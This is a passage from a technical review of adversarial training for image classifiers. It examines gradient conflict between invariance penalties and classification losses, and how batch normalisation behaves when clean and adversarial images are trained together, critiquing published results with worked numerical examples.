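In the symmetric loss of Waseda and colleagues, the penalty can move either the clean representation z or the adversarial representation z′. To separate the two effects, they used the stop-gradient operation, written sg, which treats a quantity as a constant when the program computes gradients. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged. The penalty then splits into two one-way terms:

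$$\text{Dist}(z,z') = \tfrac12\,\text{Dist}\big(z',\text{sg}(z)\big) + \tfrac12\,\text{Dist}\big(\text{sg}(z'),z\big)$$

The first term moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one. The second moves the clean representation towards the adversarial one.

The equation is correct for the value of the penalty but not for its gradient. Both terms on the right have the same value as the full penalty, so their average does too. But by the chain rule, the gradient of the full penalty is the sum of the two one-way gradients, and the right-hand side gives only half that sum. The missing factor of two does not change the direction of the update, and a larger penalty weight γ can make up for it.

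The smallest possible network shows how the two terms interact. It has one weight, w = 1, and one input, x = 1, and its representation is z = wx = 1. The attacker adds δ = 0.1 to the input, so z′ = w(x + δ) = 1.1. With the squared distance (z′ − z)² as the penalty, the gradients with respect to w are:

- adversarial to clean: 2(z′ − z)(x + δ) = 2 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.22
- clean to adversarial: −2(z′ − z)x = −2 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.20
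- full penalty: 2wδ² = 0.02

The two one-way gradients have opposite signs, and each is about ten times as large as their sum. Training on the first term lowers w, and training on the second raises it.

Suppose the network classifies by comparing z with a threshold, and this input belongs to the class with low outputs. The attacker has therefore raised the output, and the classification loss pushes w down. The adversarial-to-clean term also pushes w down, but the clean-to-adversarial term pushes it up. If the input belongs to the other class, the attacker chooses δ = −0.1, and the classification loss pushes w up. The adversarial-to-clean gradient is then −0.18 and the clean-to-adversarial gradient is 0.20, so again only the clean-to-adversarial term conflicts with classification. The full penalty has a gradient of 0.02 in both cases, so it agrees weakly with classification for the low-output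 class and conflicts weakly for the other.

In this example, the clean-to-adversarial term increases the distance. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 1.02, which moves z from 1 to 1.02, closer to the old z′ of 1.1. But z′ depends on the same weight and moves to 1.122, so the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.102.

Waseda and colleagues used cosine distance, which is always zero between two positive numbers, so the example can't reproduce their penalty exactly. The near-cancellation should still occur in longer representations. The penalty pushes z and z′ in almost opposite directions, and these pushes mostly cancel if a change in the weights affects both representations in almost the same way. The combined push is then weak compared with either push alone, but this doesn't imply that the penalty lowers accuracy.

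### Measurements during training

Waseda and colleagues measured the gradients while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the symmetric loss. The cosine similarity between the classification and penalty gradients stayed near zero, averaging 0.06, and more than 40% of the parameters had conflicting gradients. When they varied the batch size, this share was around 50% and seemed to rise slightly with larger batches. They concluded that the conflict exists across the whole input distribution and isn't caused by small batches.

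These figures are weak evidence of a conflict. Two unrelated gradients would also have a cosine near zero, and about half of their entries would have opposite signs. Their inner product would also be negative in about half of the layers. Larger batches wouldn't change these shares for unrelated gradients, but they should push them clearly above half if the gradients opposed each other and noise was hiding it.

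The average cosine of 0.06 is positive, so the gradients as a whole do not conflict on average by Yu and colleagues' definition, and a small gradient step on the classification loss also slightly lowers the penalty. Some updates or layers may still conflict. Waseda and colleagues found negative cosines in many layers with TRADES.

Their measurements of the one-way terms are more convincing. The clean-to-adversarial term alone conflicted strongly with classification, while training with only the adversarial-to-clean term gave an average cosine of 0.68 with the classification gradient. If the penalty's gradient were unrelated to the classification gradient, one term would not clearly oppose classification while the other clearly agreed with it. The full penalty's near-zero cosine therefore seems to come mainly from the two terms cancelling, as in the one-weight network.

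Waseda and colleagues explain the difference with a single linear layer. If W is its weight matrix, a clean image x has the representation z = Wᵀx, and an attack that adds a perturbation δ changes this to z′ = z + Wᵀδ. Moving z′ towards z trains the network to shrink the disturbance Wᵀδ, whereas moving z towards z′ adds the disturbance to the clean representation. This corrupts the clean representation because the disturbance depends on δ, which the network can't predict from the clean image.

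A more direct reason is that the attack maximises the classification loss, so the network classifies z′ worse than z. Moving the clean representation towards z′ should therefore usually raise the loss, and moving the adversarial one towards z should usually lower it. Almost any invariance penalty on adversarial examples should show this pattern, including penalties that work well.

A high cosine isn't always an advantage, either. If the penalty's gradient were identical to the classification gradient, the cosine would be 1, but the penalty would only make the steps longer and the network would learn nothing new from it. A cosine of 0.68 may partly reflect such an overlap, because the penalty acts much like the label on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

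### Removing the conflicting half

If the clean-to-adversarial term causes the loss of accuracy, dropping it should recover some of it. Waseda and colleagues tried this by putting a stop-gradient on the clean representation, so the penalty could move only the adversarial one. The table compares the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent.

| Penalty | Average cosine | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
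|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.06 | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| Adversarial to clean only | 0.68 | 82.47 | 45.21 |

The cosine rose sharply, but both accuracies fell instead of improving as expected. The drop in clean accuracy is small enough to be partly chance, since repeated runs of the team's final method varied by about 0.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in robust accuracy.

They also tested other changes to the same network, alone and in combination, for eight versions in total. Versions with a higher cosine did not reliably have higher accuracy. The version with the highest cosine, 0.68, had the lowest clean accuracy. Giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation layers raised both clean and PGD accuracy, although the cosine was still only 0.14. The two most accurate versions had high cosines, 0.52 and 0.59, but both combined stop-gradient with separate batch normalisation.

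Stop-gradient alone did better in two of the other three settings, improving the trade-off for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but not for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. There was plenty of room for improvement in the first case, because the symmetric loss had left robust accuracy five points below that of plain adversarial training.

Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that removing the conflict doesn't necessarily help. They argue that stop-gradient also weakens the penalty by removing the clean-to-adversarial term, so clean and adversarial representations drift further apart during training. Shared batch normalisation layers then have to handle two increasingly different kinds of input. If this explanation is right, stop-gradient should help once each kind of input has its own normalisation. In the eight-version comparison, adding stop-gradient to separate normalisation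 raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points but hardly changed robust accuracy under PGD.

Waseda and colleagues found that stop-gradient increases the distance between z and z′. But they measured Euclidean distance, which also grows when all the activations get larger, whereas the penalty uses cosine distance, which doesn't. The Euclidean distance also grew during ordinary training and plain adversarial training. They attribute this to the models' growing accuracy, which they think makes harmful perturbations easier to find. A larger distance is therefore not clear evidence that the penalty has become weaker.

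In the one-weight network, dropping the clean-to-adversarial term instead raises the penalty's gradient from 0.02 to 0.22, because that term had been cancelling most of the remaining gradient. If real networks behave even partly like this, adding stop-gradient at the same γ changes the penalty's effective strength as well as its direction. Separating the two effects would require varying γ for both versions and comparing their trade-off curves. Otherwise, some of the gains and losses attributed to stop-gradient may come from a penalty that is too strong or too weak for the network.

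### Another way to change the gradients in TRADES

TRADES has no stop-gradient either, so its penalty moves both the clean and the adversarial output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence treats the two differently. Let a be the logits for the clean image and b those for the adversarial image, and let p and q be the corresponding probabilities. The gradients of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the logits are

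$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial a_j} = p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \text{KL}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial b_j} = q_j - p_j$$

In the earlier worked example, the clean probabilities were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the adversarial ones were (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the divergence was 0.208. The gradient of the divergence is about (0.25, −0.22, −0.02) for the clean logits and (−0.3, 0.3, 0) for the adversarial logits. Training moves against these gradients, so it lowers the first class's clean logit and raises the second's, and does the reverse for the adversarial logits.

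If the first class is correct, the clean classification loss has the gradient (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its cosine with the penalty's gradient for the clean logits is about −0.97, so the penalty pushes the clean logits in almost the opposite direction to the classification loss. For the adversarial logits, the penalty pushes towards the correct class. The conflict that Waseda and colleagues measured in the weights of TRADES therefore already appears in the logits.

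Cui and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the divergence has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses:

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k} \text{sg}(p_j p_k)\Big[(a_j-a_k) - \text{sg}(b_j-b_k)\Big]^2 \;-\; \sum_k \text{sg}(p_k)\ln q_k$$

The first part is a weighted squared error on the differences between logits, and its gradient flows only through the clean output. The second is a cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as soft labels, and its gradient flows only through the adversarial output.

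They then removed the stop-gradient around b_j − b_k, so the squared error also moves the adversarial output. If the two parts keep the weights in the formula, the gradient for the adversarial logits in the example grows from (−0.3, 0.3, 0) to about (−0.55, 0.52, 0.02), while the clean gradient stays the same. They also replaced the weights p_j p_k, which depend on a single image, with averages for the image's class.

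Waseda and colleagues use stop-gradient to remove the invariance loss's gradient on the clean representation. Cui and colleagues keep the gradient on the clean output and nearly double the one on the adversarial output, yet training with their loss set a record on RobustBench. A network can evidently be robust without removing the conflicting term. Both changes increase the adversarial side's share of the gradient, which may be what helps. The record isn't enough to confirm this, because the class averages and the rest of the training recipe also contributed to it.

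### Conflict between clean and adversarial classification

A conflict can also arise without any invariance penalty, between the clean and adversarial classification losses of hybrid adversarial training. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, blame this conflict for the poor trade-off that a fixed weighted average achieves. They measure it by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

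where g_c and g_a are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. This isn't the usual definition of conflict. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5, μ is 3, although a small step down either loss lowers the other. The measure also falls whenever the gradients get shorter, as they tend to do when training converges.

Their theorem limits how large μ can become. For a small perturbation δ, the adversarial gradient is approximately g_c + Hδ, where the matrix H describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. It follows that

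$$\mu \le \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. The limit grows with the square of the perturbation's length. For a perturbation of at most ε per value, Xue and colleagues give a limit proportional to d²ε², where d is the number of input values. But the squared length is a sum of d terms, each at most ε², so dε² is enough. For CIFAR images at 8/255, dε² is about 3, while d²ε² is about 9,300. Either way, an upper limit that grows with the budget doesn't prove that the conflict itself grows.

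To test the theorem, they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from twos, because a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly for this model. As they raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost in proportion to the square of the budget, while both clean and robust accuracy fell. They took this as a sign that conflict harms both. However, a larger budget makes the task harder in any case, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of conflict from that of a stronger attacker.

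Their training method sets a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient, usually 0.8 or 0.9. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and the cosine between them.
2. If the cosine is at most γ, add just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine between the result and the clean gradient to γ.
3. If the cosine is above γ, use the clean gradient alone.

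For two gradients of length 1 at right angles and γ = 0.8, the update is the adversarial gradient plus 1.33 times the clean one. If their cosine is −0.6, the factor rises to 1.67, so more conflict puts more weight on clean images. The update also changes oddly, from only the adversarial gradient at a cosine of exactly 0.8 to only the clean gradient just above 0.8.

The published results look excellent at first. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% when trained on an equal mix of both losses. The table gives robust accuracies in percent. AutoPGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack.

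| Attack | Budget | Equal mix | Conflict-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 47.03 | 74.42 |
| PGD | 32/255 | 38.77 | 70.33 |
| AutoPGD | 8/255 | 39.96 | 63.01 |
| AutoPGD | 32/255 | 15.89 | 44.55 |

These results suggest gradient masking or a weak attack. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 lowers accuracy under PGD by only four points, although perturbations that large can turn one class into another on CIFAR-10. The appendix of the 2024 version reports that the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 35.17%, less than half its PGD accuracy. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy rises to 90.09% and AutoAttack accuracy falls to 24.72%. Waseda and colleagues used plain adversarial training on the same type of network and obtained 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% AutoAttack accuracy. Conflict-aware training therefore seems to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy under the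 stronger attack, though the two teams' training recipes differ.

Xue and colleagues tried to rule out masking with the gradient-free Square Attack. Their network kept 73.44% accuracy and the equal mix kept 68.08%, but an undefended network kept 70.30%. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial changes within the same budget reduce such a network's accuracy to 0%, so this attack was much too weak to rule out masking.

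The 2025 conference version by Xue and colleagues repeats the PGD and AutoPGD results. It also reports better trade-offs when fine-tuning large pretrained image networks on photographs of birds and dogs. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller than on CIFAR-10.

### Subtracting the clean gradient

Conflict-aware training usually adds clean gradient to the adversarial one. An October 2026 method does the reverse. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, argue that the angle between two gradients reveals little about whether an update makes the network more robust, and they measure the effect directly. They start from three gradients:

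- one from the clean images
- one from the adversarial images
- one from the adversarial images after a small, harmful change to the network's weights, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)

For each batch, the program takes a small trial step along each gradient and records how the margin changes on the adversarial images. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the network is right. The program then undoes the trial steps and combines the gradients into a single update:

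$$g = \beta_{\text{clean}}\,g_{\text{clean}} + \beta_{\text{adv}}\,g_{\text{adv}} + \beta_{\text{awp}}\,g_{\text{awp}}$$

The method picks the coefficients that should produce the largest margins, with most weight on images whose margins are small or negative. The coefficients must sum to 1, and the length of the vector (β_clean, β_adv, β_awp) can't exceed a set radius R. Unlike the weights in a weighted average of losses, the coefficients can be negative.

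The clean coefficient soon became negative in nearly every batch. The radius R keeps it from falling below about −0.12 at R = 0.8, −0.33 at R = 1 and −0.53 at R = 1.2. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training and AWP alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent. ImageNet-100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, and its perturbation budget is 4/255 instead of 8/255.

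| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.00 / 49.12 | 82.62 / 51.07 | 83.75 / 51.25 | 79.77 / 49.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.74 / 51.84 | 86.13 / 53.51 | 85.30 / 53.98 | 83.27 / 51.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.69 / 24.42 | 53.96 / 25.78 | 57.80 / 27.53 | 50.70 / 26.77 |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 75.86 / 44.81 | 73.02 / 43.21 | 73.53 / 45.36 | 69.07 / 44.57 |

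On CIFAR-100, ExGrad at R = 0.8 beats AWP by 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points of robust accuracy. The gains elsewhere are smaller, and in two rows clean accuracy is lower than with adversarial training. Ye and colleagues averaged three runs but chose each run's final network by its PGD accuracy on the test images, so all the figures may be slightly too high. Each pass through the training data takes 45% longer with ExGrad than with AWP.

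In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment on the effect of the subtraction itself, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient at several values and let the program set the other two, with R = 1.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91 | 55.53 |
| 0 | 83.27 | 56.44 |
| −0.1 | 81.81 | 57.12 |
| −0.2 | 81.17 | 57.40 |

Here, changing the coefficient raises one accuracy only by lowering the other. Moving it from 0.1 to −0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises PGD accuracy by 1.9. That gain may not hold against stronger attacks. When Ye and colleagues raised R from 0.8 to 1.2 on the same network, PGD accuracy rose by 2.7 points but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.3. They did not repeat the fixed-coefficient test on CIFAR-100, so the large improvement there may come mostly from combining the two adversarial gradients rather than from the subtraction.

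An update with a negative clean coefficient can still reduce the clean loss. Ye and colleagues measured the update's component along the clean gradient. Late in training on CIFAR-10 with R = 0.8, this component averaged 73% of the clean gradient's length and was never negative. Since the clean coefficient was negative, the component must have come from the two adversarial gradients, which therefore aligned with the clean gradient far more than they opposed it. Subtracting a little of the clean gradient removed only part of this overlap. At R = 1.2, the component averaged about 15% of the clean gradient's length, and about a fifth of the late updates pointed against the clean gradient.

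## Batch normalisation on mixed clean and adversarial inputs

Waseda and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to batch normalisation as well as gradient conflict. A batch normalisation layer rescales a network's activations using averages over many images. Classical adversarial training sends only perturbed images through these layers, but an invariance penalty needs the clean images as well, so the averages cover both kinds. Waseda and colleagues call this the mixture distribution problem and address it by giving each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers. Separate layers help in their experiments, but other researchers' results suggest that they help for a different reason.

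### What a batch normalisation layer does

At each layer, a convolutional network such as ResNet-18 computes many channels, each holding the responses of one learned filter across the image. Batch normalisation treats every channel separately and replaces each activation x with

$$y = s\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations. The layer computes these normalisation statistics from the data. The scale s and offset b are the affine parameters, which are learned by gradient descent along with the network's other weights.

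During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and also keeps a running average of each, for example 90% of the old average plus 10% of the new value. During testing, it uses the stored averages, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Suppose a channel has activations 1 and 3 for two clean images, and 5 and 7 for two adversarial ones. The clean mean is 2, the adversarial mean is 6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The four values together have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. With s = 1 and b = 0, the layer's output is as follows.

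| Statistics | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Measured together | −1.34, −0.45 | 0.45, 1.34 |
| Measured apart | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Most image networks then set negative activations to zero. After joint standardising, this would erase the channel's response to both clean images.

Separate affine parameters can fix this even if the statistics stay shared. With s = √5 for both groups, b = 2 for the clean images and b = −2 for the adversarial ones, the joint values become −1, 1, −1 and 1 again. Separate statistics with shared affine parameters, however, give both groups the same mean and spread in every channel, so they can't amplify a channel for one group and suppress it for the other.

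### The mixture hypothesis

The idea that mixed statistics harm robustness comes from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019). They trained a ResNet-152, a much deeper version of ResNet-18, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacks pushed the network towards a randomly chosen wrong class, using 30 PGD steps in training and up to 2,000 in testing. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Mixed" means hybrid adversarial training with equal weights.

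| Training | Normalisation | Clean | 10-step attack | 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared batch | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Mixed, with logit pairing | Shared batch | 73.5 | 48.8 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial images only | Batch | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Mixed | Separate batch | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Mixed | Shared group | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |

Leaving out the clean images raised robust accuracy under the strong attack by 18.3 points, far more than logit pairing did. But accuracy did not rise steadily as the share of clean images fell. It was only 15.3% when 60% of them were kept, lower than when all of them were.

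Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that a shared layer can't estimate good statistics for the mixture. Three findings supported this:

- Separate batch normalisation layers restored nearly all of the robustness, although the network still trained on clean images.
- So did group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and therefore never mixes images.
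- In 20 randomly chosen channels, the clean and adversarial layers had clearly different running means and variances.

A network with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images has to use one set or the other on each test image, with no indication of whether an attacker has altered it. With the clean layers, Xie and Yuille's network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network. With the adversarial layers, it reached 64.4% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy, close to the results of training on adversarial images only. Separate layers therefore prevent mixed training from failing, but here they barely improve on adversarial training. Group normalisation did better, with clean accuracy five points higher than adversarial training and almost the same robust accuracy.

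The results under the weaker attack suggest another cause of the failure, gradient masking. Mixed training with shared layers looks the most robust of all under a ten-step attack, but with 2,000 steps its accuracy falls by 35 points, compared with 13 for adversarial-only training, which is a typical sign of masking. When Xie and Yuille trained with five attack steps instead of 30, mixed training with shared layers ended at 0% under the strong attack, compared with 31.2% for separate layers and 35.9% for adversarial images only. Masking would explain why the strength of the training attack matters so much, because a network can more easily learn to mislead a short attack than a long one. It isn't obvious how poorly estimated statistics would have this effect.

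Logit pairing follows the same pattern. Xie and Yuille trained their version with settings close to those of Kannan and colleagues, including a ten-step training attack. Its accuracy was 38.1% under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that a longer attack defeats the released model. In the ResNet-152, lengthening the training attack from ten to 30 steps raised accuracy under the strong attack from 3.3% to 23.0%. Adding logit pairing to mixed training raised accuracy under attack by only 2.1 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

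Normalisation statistics can affect robustness even without mixed inputs. In the network trained only on adversarial images, Xie and Yuille found channels whose batch variance still differed from the running variance late in training. Using the running statistics for the last ten passes through the data, so that the layers behaved the same in training and testing, raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

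### Removing batch normalisation

If shared statistics are the problem, a network without batch normalisation should avoid it. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tries this with NoFrost, which trains a type of ResNet on equal parts clean and adversarial images. The network standardises the weights in each layer instead of the activations.

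On ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-50 trained with NoFrost reached 74.06% clean accuracy, only two points below the 76.06% from ordinary training. The same mixed training with batch normalisation reached 59.28%. NoFrost also raised robust accuracy over the batch-normalised network, from 13.57% to 22.45% under PGD. Under a faster version of AutoAttack that uses two of its four attacks, robust accuracy rose from 6.23% to 9.36%, so the network still misclassified about nine in ten images.

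Another comparison suggests that mixed statistics were not the main obstacle. Instance normalisation standardises each channel within a single image, so it can't mix statistics from clean and adversarial images either. In a ResNet-26, replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 56.78% and PGD accuracy from 10.55% to 11.06%. NoFrost reached 70.13% and 12.24%. Most of NoFrost's gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from another property of the network, such as its standardised weights.

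### Separate statistics or separate affine parameters

Using separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images separates both the statistics and the affine parameters (scales and offsets). Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested whether the statistics have to be separate. They trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. With fully shared layers, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training, while fully separate layers kept it above 34%. Sharing the statistics but keeping separate affine parameters worked as well as fully separate layers.

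They then replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation and with layer normalisation, which computes one mean and variance from all of an image's activations at a layer. Neither uses other images, so according to the mixture hypothesis sharing parameters should work with both. But robust accuracy with shared parameters again ended near zero. Separate scales and offsets raised it to the level of separate batch normalisation.

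Rebuffi and colleagues' result contradicts Xie and Yuille's good result with group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which can cause any wrong prediction rather than having to produce a randomly chosen one. The training attacks also differed: Rebuffi and colleagues used two steps, while Xie and Yuille used 30. Mixed training with shared batch normalisation fails most severely when the training attack has few steps, so the same may be true with group normalisation.

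Zhang and colleagues separated the two factors in both directions, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then under AutoAttack. Where the network has two sets of statistics or parameters, the figures use the adversarial set.

| Statistics | Affine parameters | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 / 7.03 | 93.70 / 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 / 46.19 | 61.84 / 23.14 |
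| Shared | Separate | 81.86 / 44.63 | 60.02 / 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49 / 42.96 | 55.91 / 10.64 |

Xie and Yuille regarded small datasets and smaller budgets as exceptions, where mixed training with shared layers still produces a robust network. However, the network in the first row looks robust under PGD but isn't robust under AutoAttack.

At the usual perturbation budget, separating only the statistics or only the affine parameters prevents most of the failure. Separate statistics give 3.6 points more clean accuracy but 1.7 points less robust accuracy than separate affine parameters, so neither is clearly better. At 16/255, separate affine parameters match fully separate layers, while separate statistics reach less than half their robust accuracy.

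The network with separate statistics and shared affine parameters also does well at 8/255 when it uses its clean statistics. Its clean accuracy is 89.22%, which is 6.5 points higher than with fully separate layers, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.95%, which is 3.2 points lower. But at 16/255, using the clean statistics leaves it with no robustness.

Separate affine parameters might succeed by undoing the effect of mixed statistics, as they did in the four-activation example. The results at 16/255 alone therefore don't disprove the mixture hypothesis. The failures with layer and group normalisation are stronger evidence against it, since those layers have no mixed statistics to undo. It also matters whether the clean and adversarial statistics differ as much as Xie and Yuille's plot suggests.

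### A flaw in the plot of statistics

The statistics at one layer depend on the affine parameters of the layers before it. If an earlier layer's adversarial parameters double its activations and its clean parameters do not, later means can differ by a factor of two even if the images are identical. Xie and Yuille measured the clean statistics with the clean affine parameters and the adversarial statistics with the adversarial ones. Their plot therefore reflects differences in both the images and the parameters.

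Zhang and colleagues measured the statistics again, using the same affine parameters for clean and adversarial images. The two sets of statistics were then almost the same in every layer. When they kept the images fixed and changed the affine parameters, the statistics differed widely, so most of the gap in the original plot came from the parameters.

The plot of statistics that Wang and colleagues published to support NoFrost has a similar problem. They compared a network trained only on clean images with one trained only on adversarial images, so the two networks differed in all their weights.

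Even a real gap between the batch normalisation statistics of clean and adversarial images is a poor guide to how hard the images are to classify. Zhang and colleagues found that, in an ordinary ResNet-18, adversarial changes and random noise of size 16/255 shifted the statistics by similar amounts, but only the adversarial changes destroyed the network's accuracy.

They also swapped statistics and affine parameters in a trained network with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial inputs. With the adversarial affine parameters, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.19% with statistics from adversarial images and 46.55% with statistics re-measured on clean images. With the clean affine parameters, it was close to zero with either set of statistics. Combining the adversarial parameters with the stored clean statistics gave only 9.16%, but those statistics came from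 a network using the clean parameters and didn't fit the new activations.

Results from *DAT* (2024) support this indirectly. The method uses separate batch normalisation layers for original images and artificially recombined ones, and the two sets of layers had similar means and variances but widely different scales and offsets. The support is only indirect because each set handled both unperturbed and adversarial images.

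Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a network whose scales and offsets depend on the perturbation budget ε. A small added network computes them from ε, and all other weights stay the same. With the budget set to zero, their ResNet-18 had 93.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With the budget set to 8/255, it had 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% under the same attack. Changing only the scales and offsets can turn an accurate classifier into a fairly robust one, but someone still has to choose the budget before seeing the image.

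The weights outside the batch normalisation layers also matter. Xie and Yuille took an adversarially trained ImageNet network and retrained only its batch normalisation layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining only these layers of a normally trained network on adversarial images gave 0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) found that the same kind of retraining gave a normally trained network some robustness. Training only these layers on top of random filters did not, so adjusting the affine parameters evidently adds robustness only when the filters are already useful.

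### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues concluded that mixed training involves two tasks, accurate classification and robust classification, rather than two domains, clean and adversarial images. A network can handle two tasks by sharing most of its weights and keeping a few for each. On this view, separate affine parameters would help because they let the network use the same filters in two ways.

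The separate weights for clean and adversarial images may not have to be in the normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues tested this at a perturbation size of 16/255 with fully shared batch normalisation and two output layers, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial ones. The adversarial output layer gave 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% under AutoAttack for the fully shared network and 23.14% with separate normalisation layers. A separate output layer can only reweight the final activations, whereas separate normalisation parameters can change how the whole network processes an image.

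*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the domain explanation, justifying separate batch normalisation by the mismatch between clean and adversarial distributions. It trained a network that can run at several widths and gave each width its own output layer. On CIFAR-10, the separate output layers raised clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points and accuracy under seven-step PGD by up to 7.7, even though every width already had separate normalisation layers. This shows that sharing an output layer can also cause problems, but the sharing was between widths, not between clean and adversarial images.

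If the two tasks compete for the same weights, another solution is to make the tasks more alike. Zhang and colleagues kept all the layers shared and added a Kullback-Leibler penalty like the one in TRADES. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, in percent.

| Training | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Shared layers with penalty | 68.86 | 33.61 | 23.60 |
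| Separate layers, adversarial set | 61.84 | 31.67 | 22.51 |

The penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from almost zero to 23.60%. Clean accuracy was also seven points higher with the penalty than with separate layers. The network with the penalty still computed its batch normalisation statistics from a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so the mixture can't have kept the original network from becoming robust.

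The drop in clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86% suggests how the penalty works. Without it, the network can reduce its average loss by classifying clean images almost perfectly, using patterns that an attacker can reverse, and by masking its gradients so that the training attack fails. With the penalty, relying on those patterns also adds to the loss whenever the attack succeeds, because the clean and adversarial outputs then differ. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy also shrank from 29 points to 10, a sign of much less gradient masking. This can't be a complete explanation, however, since TRADES uses the same penalty and sometimes masks gradients too.

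### What separate layers add to an invariance penalty

Waseda and colleagues trained all their networks with an invariance penalty. With shared layers and the symmetric loss, their ResNet-18 reached 46.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while Zhang and colleagues' shared network without a penalty reached 7.03%. The two teams used different learning-rate schedules and loss weights, and may have batched the images differently. Such differences can easily change robust accuracy by a few points, but probably not by 39. Together, this comparison and Zhang and colleagues' own test at 16/255 suggest that the penalty prevents most of the failure even without separate layers.

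Separate layers can then add only a smaller improvement. The table compares shared and separate layers in Waseda and colleagues' experiments, both using the symmetric loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. All test images go through the adversarial layers, so there is no need to know which images an attacker has altered.

| Dataset and network | Shared layers | Separate layers | Change in points |
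|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 84.35 / 47.96 | +1.4 / +1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 87.13 / 47.31 | +0.9 / +6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 62.41 / 22.45 | +2.2 / +2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.70 / 20.72 | 62.72 / 24.32 | +1.0 / +3.6 |

Separate batch normalisation layers raise both clean and robust accuracy in every row, so they do more than trade one for the other. This result is more consistent than the one for stop-gradient alone. Separate layers also beat the team's plain adversarial training on both measures in all four settings, though that baseline is weak. Robust accuracy rises most for the network on which the symmetric loss had performed worst.

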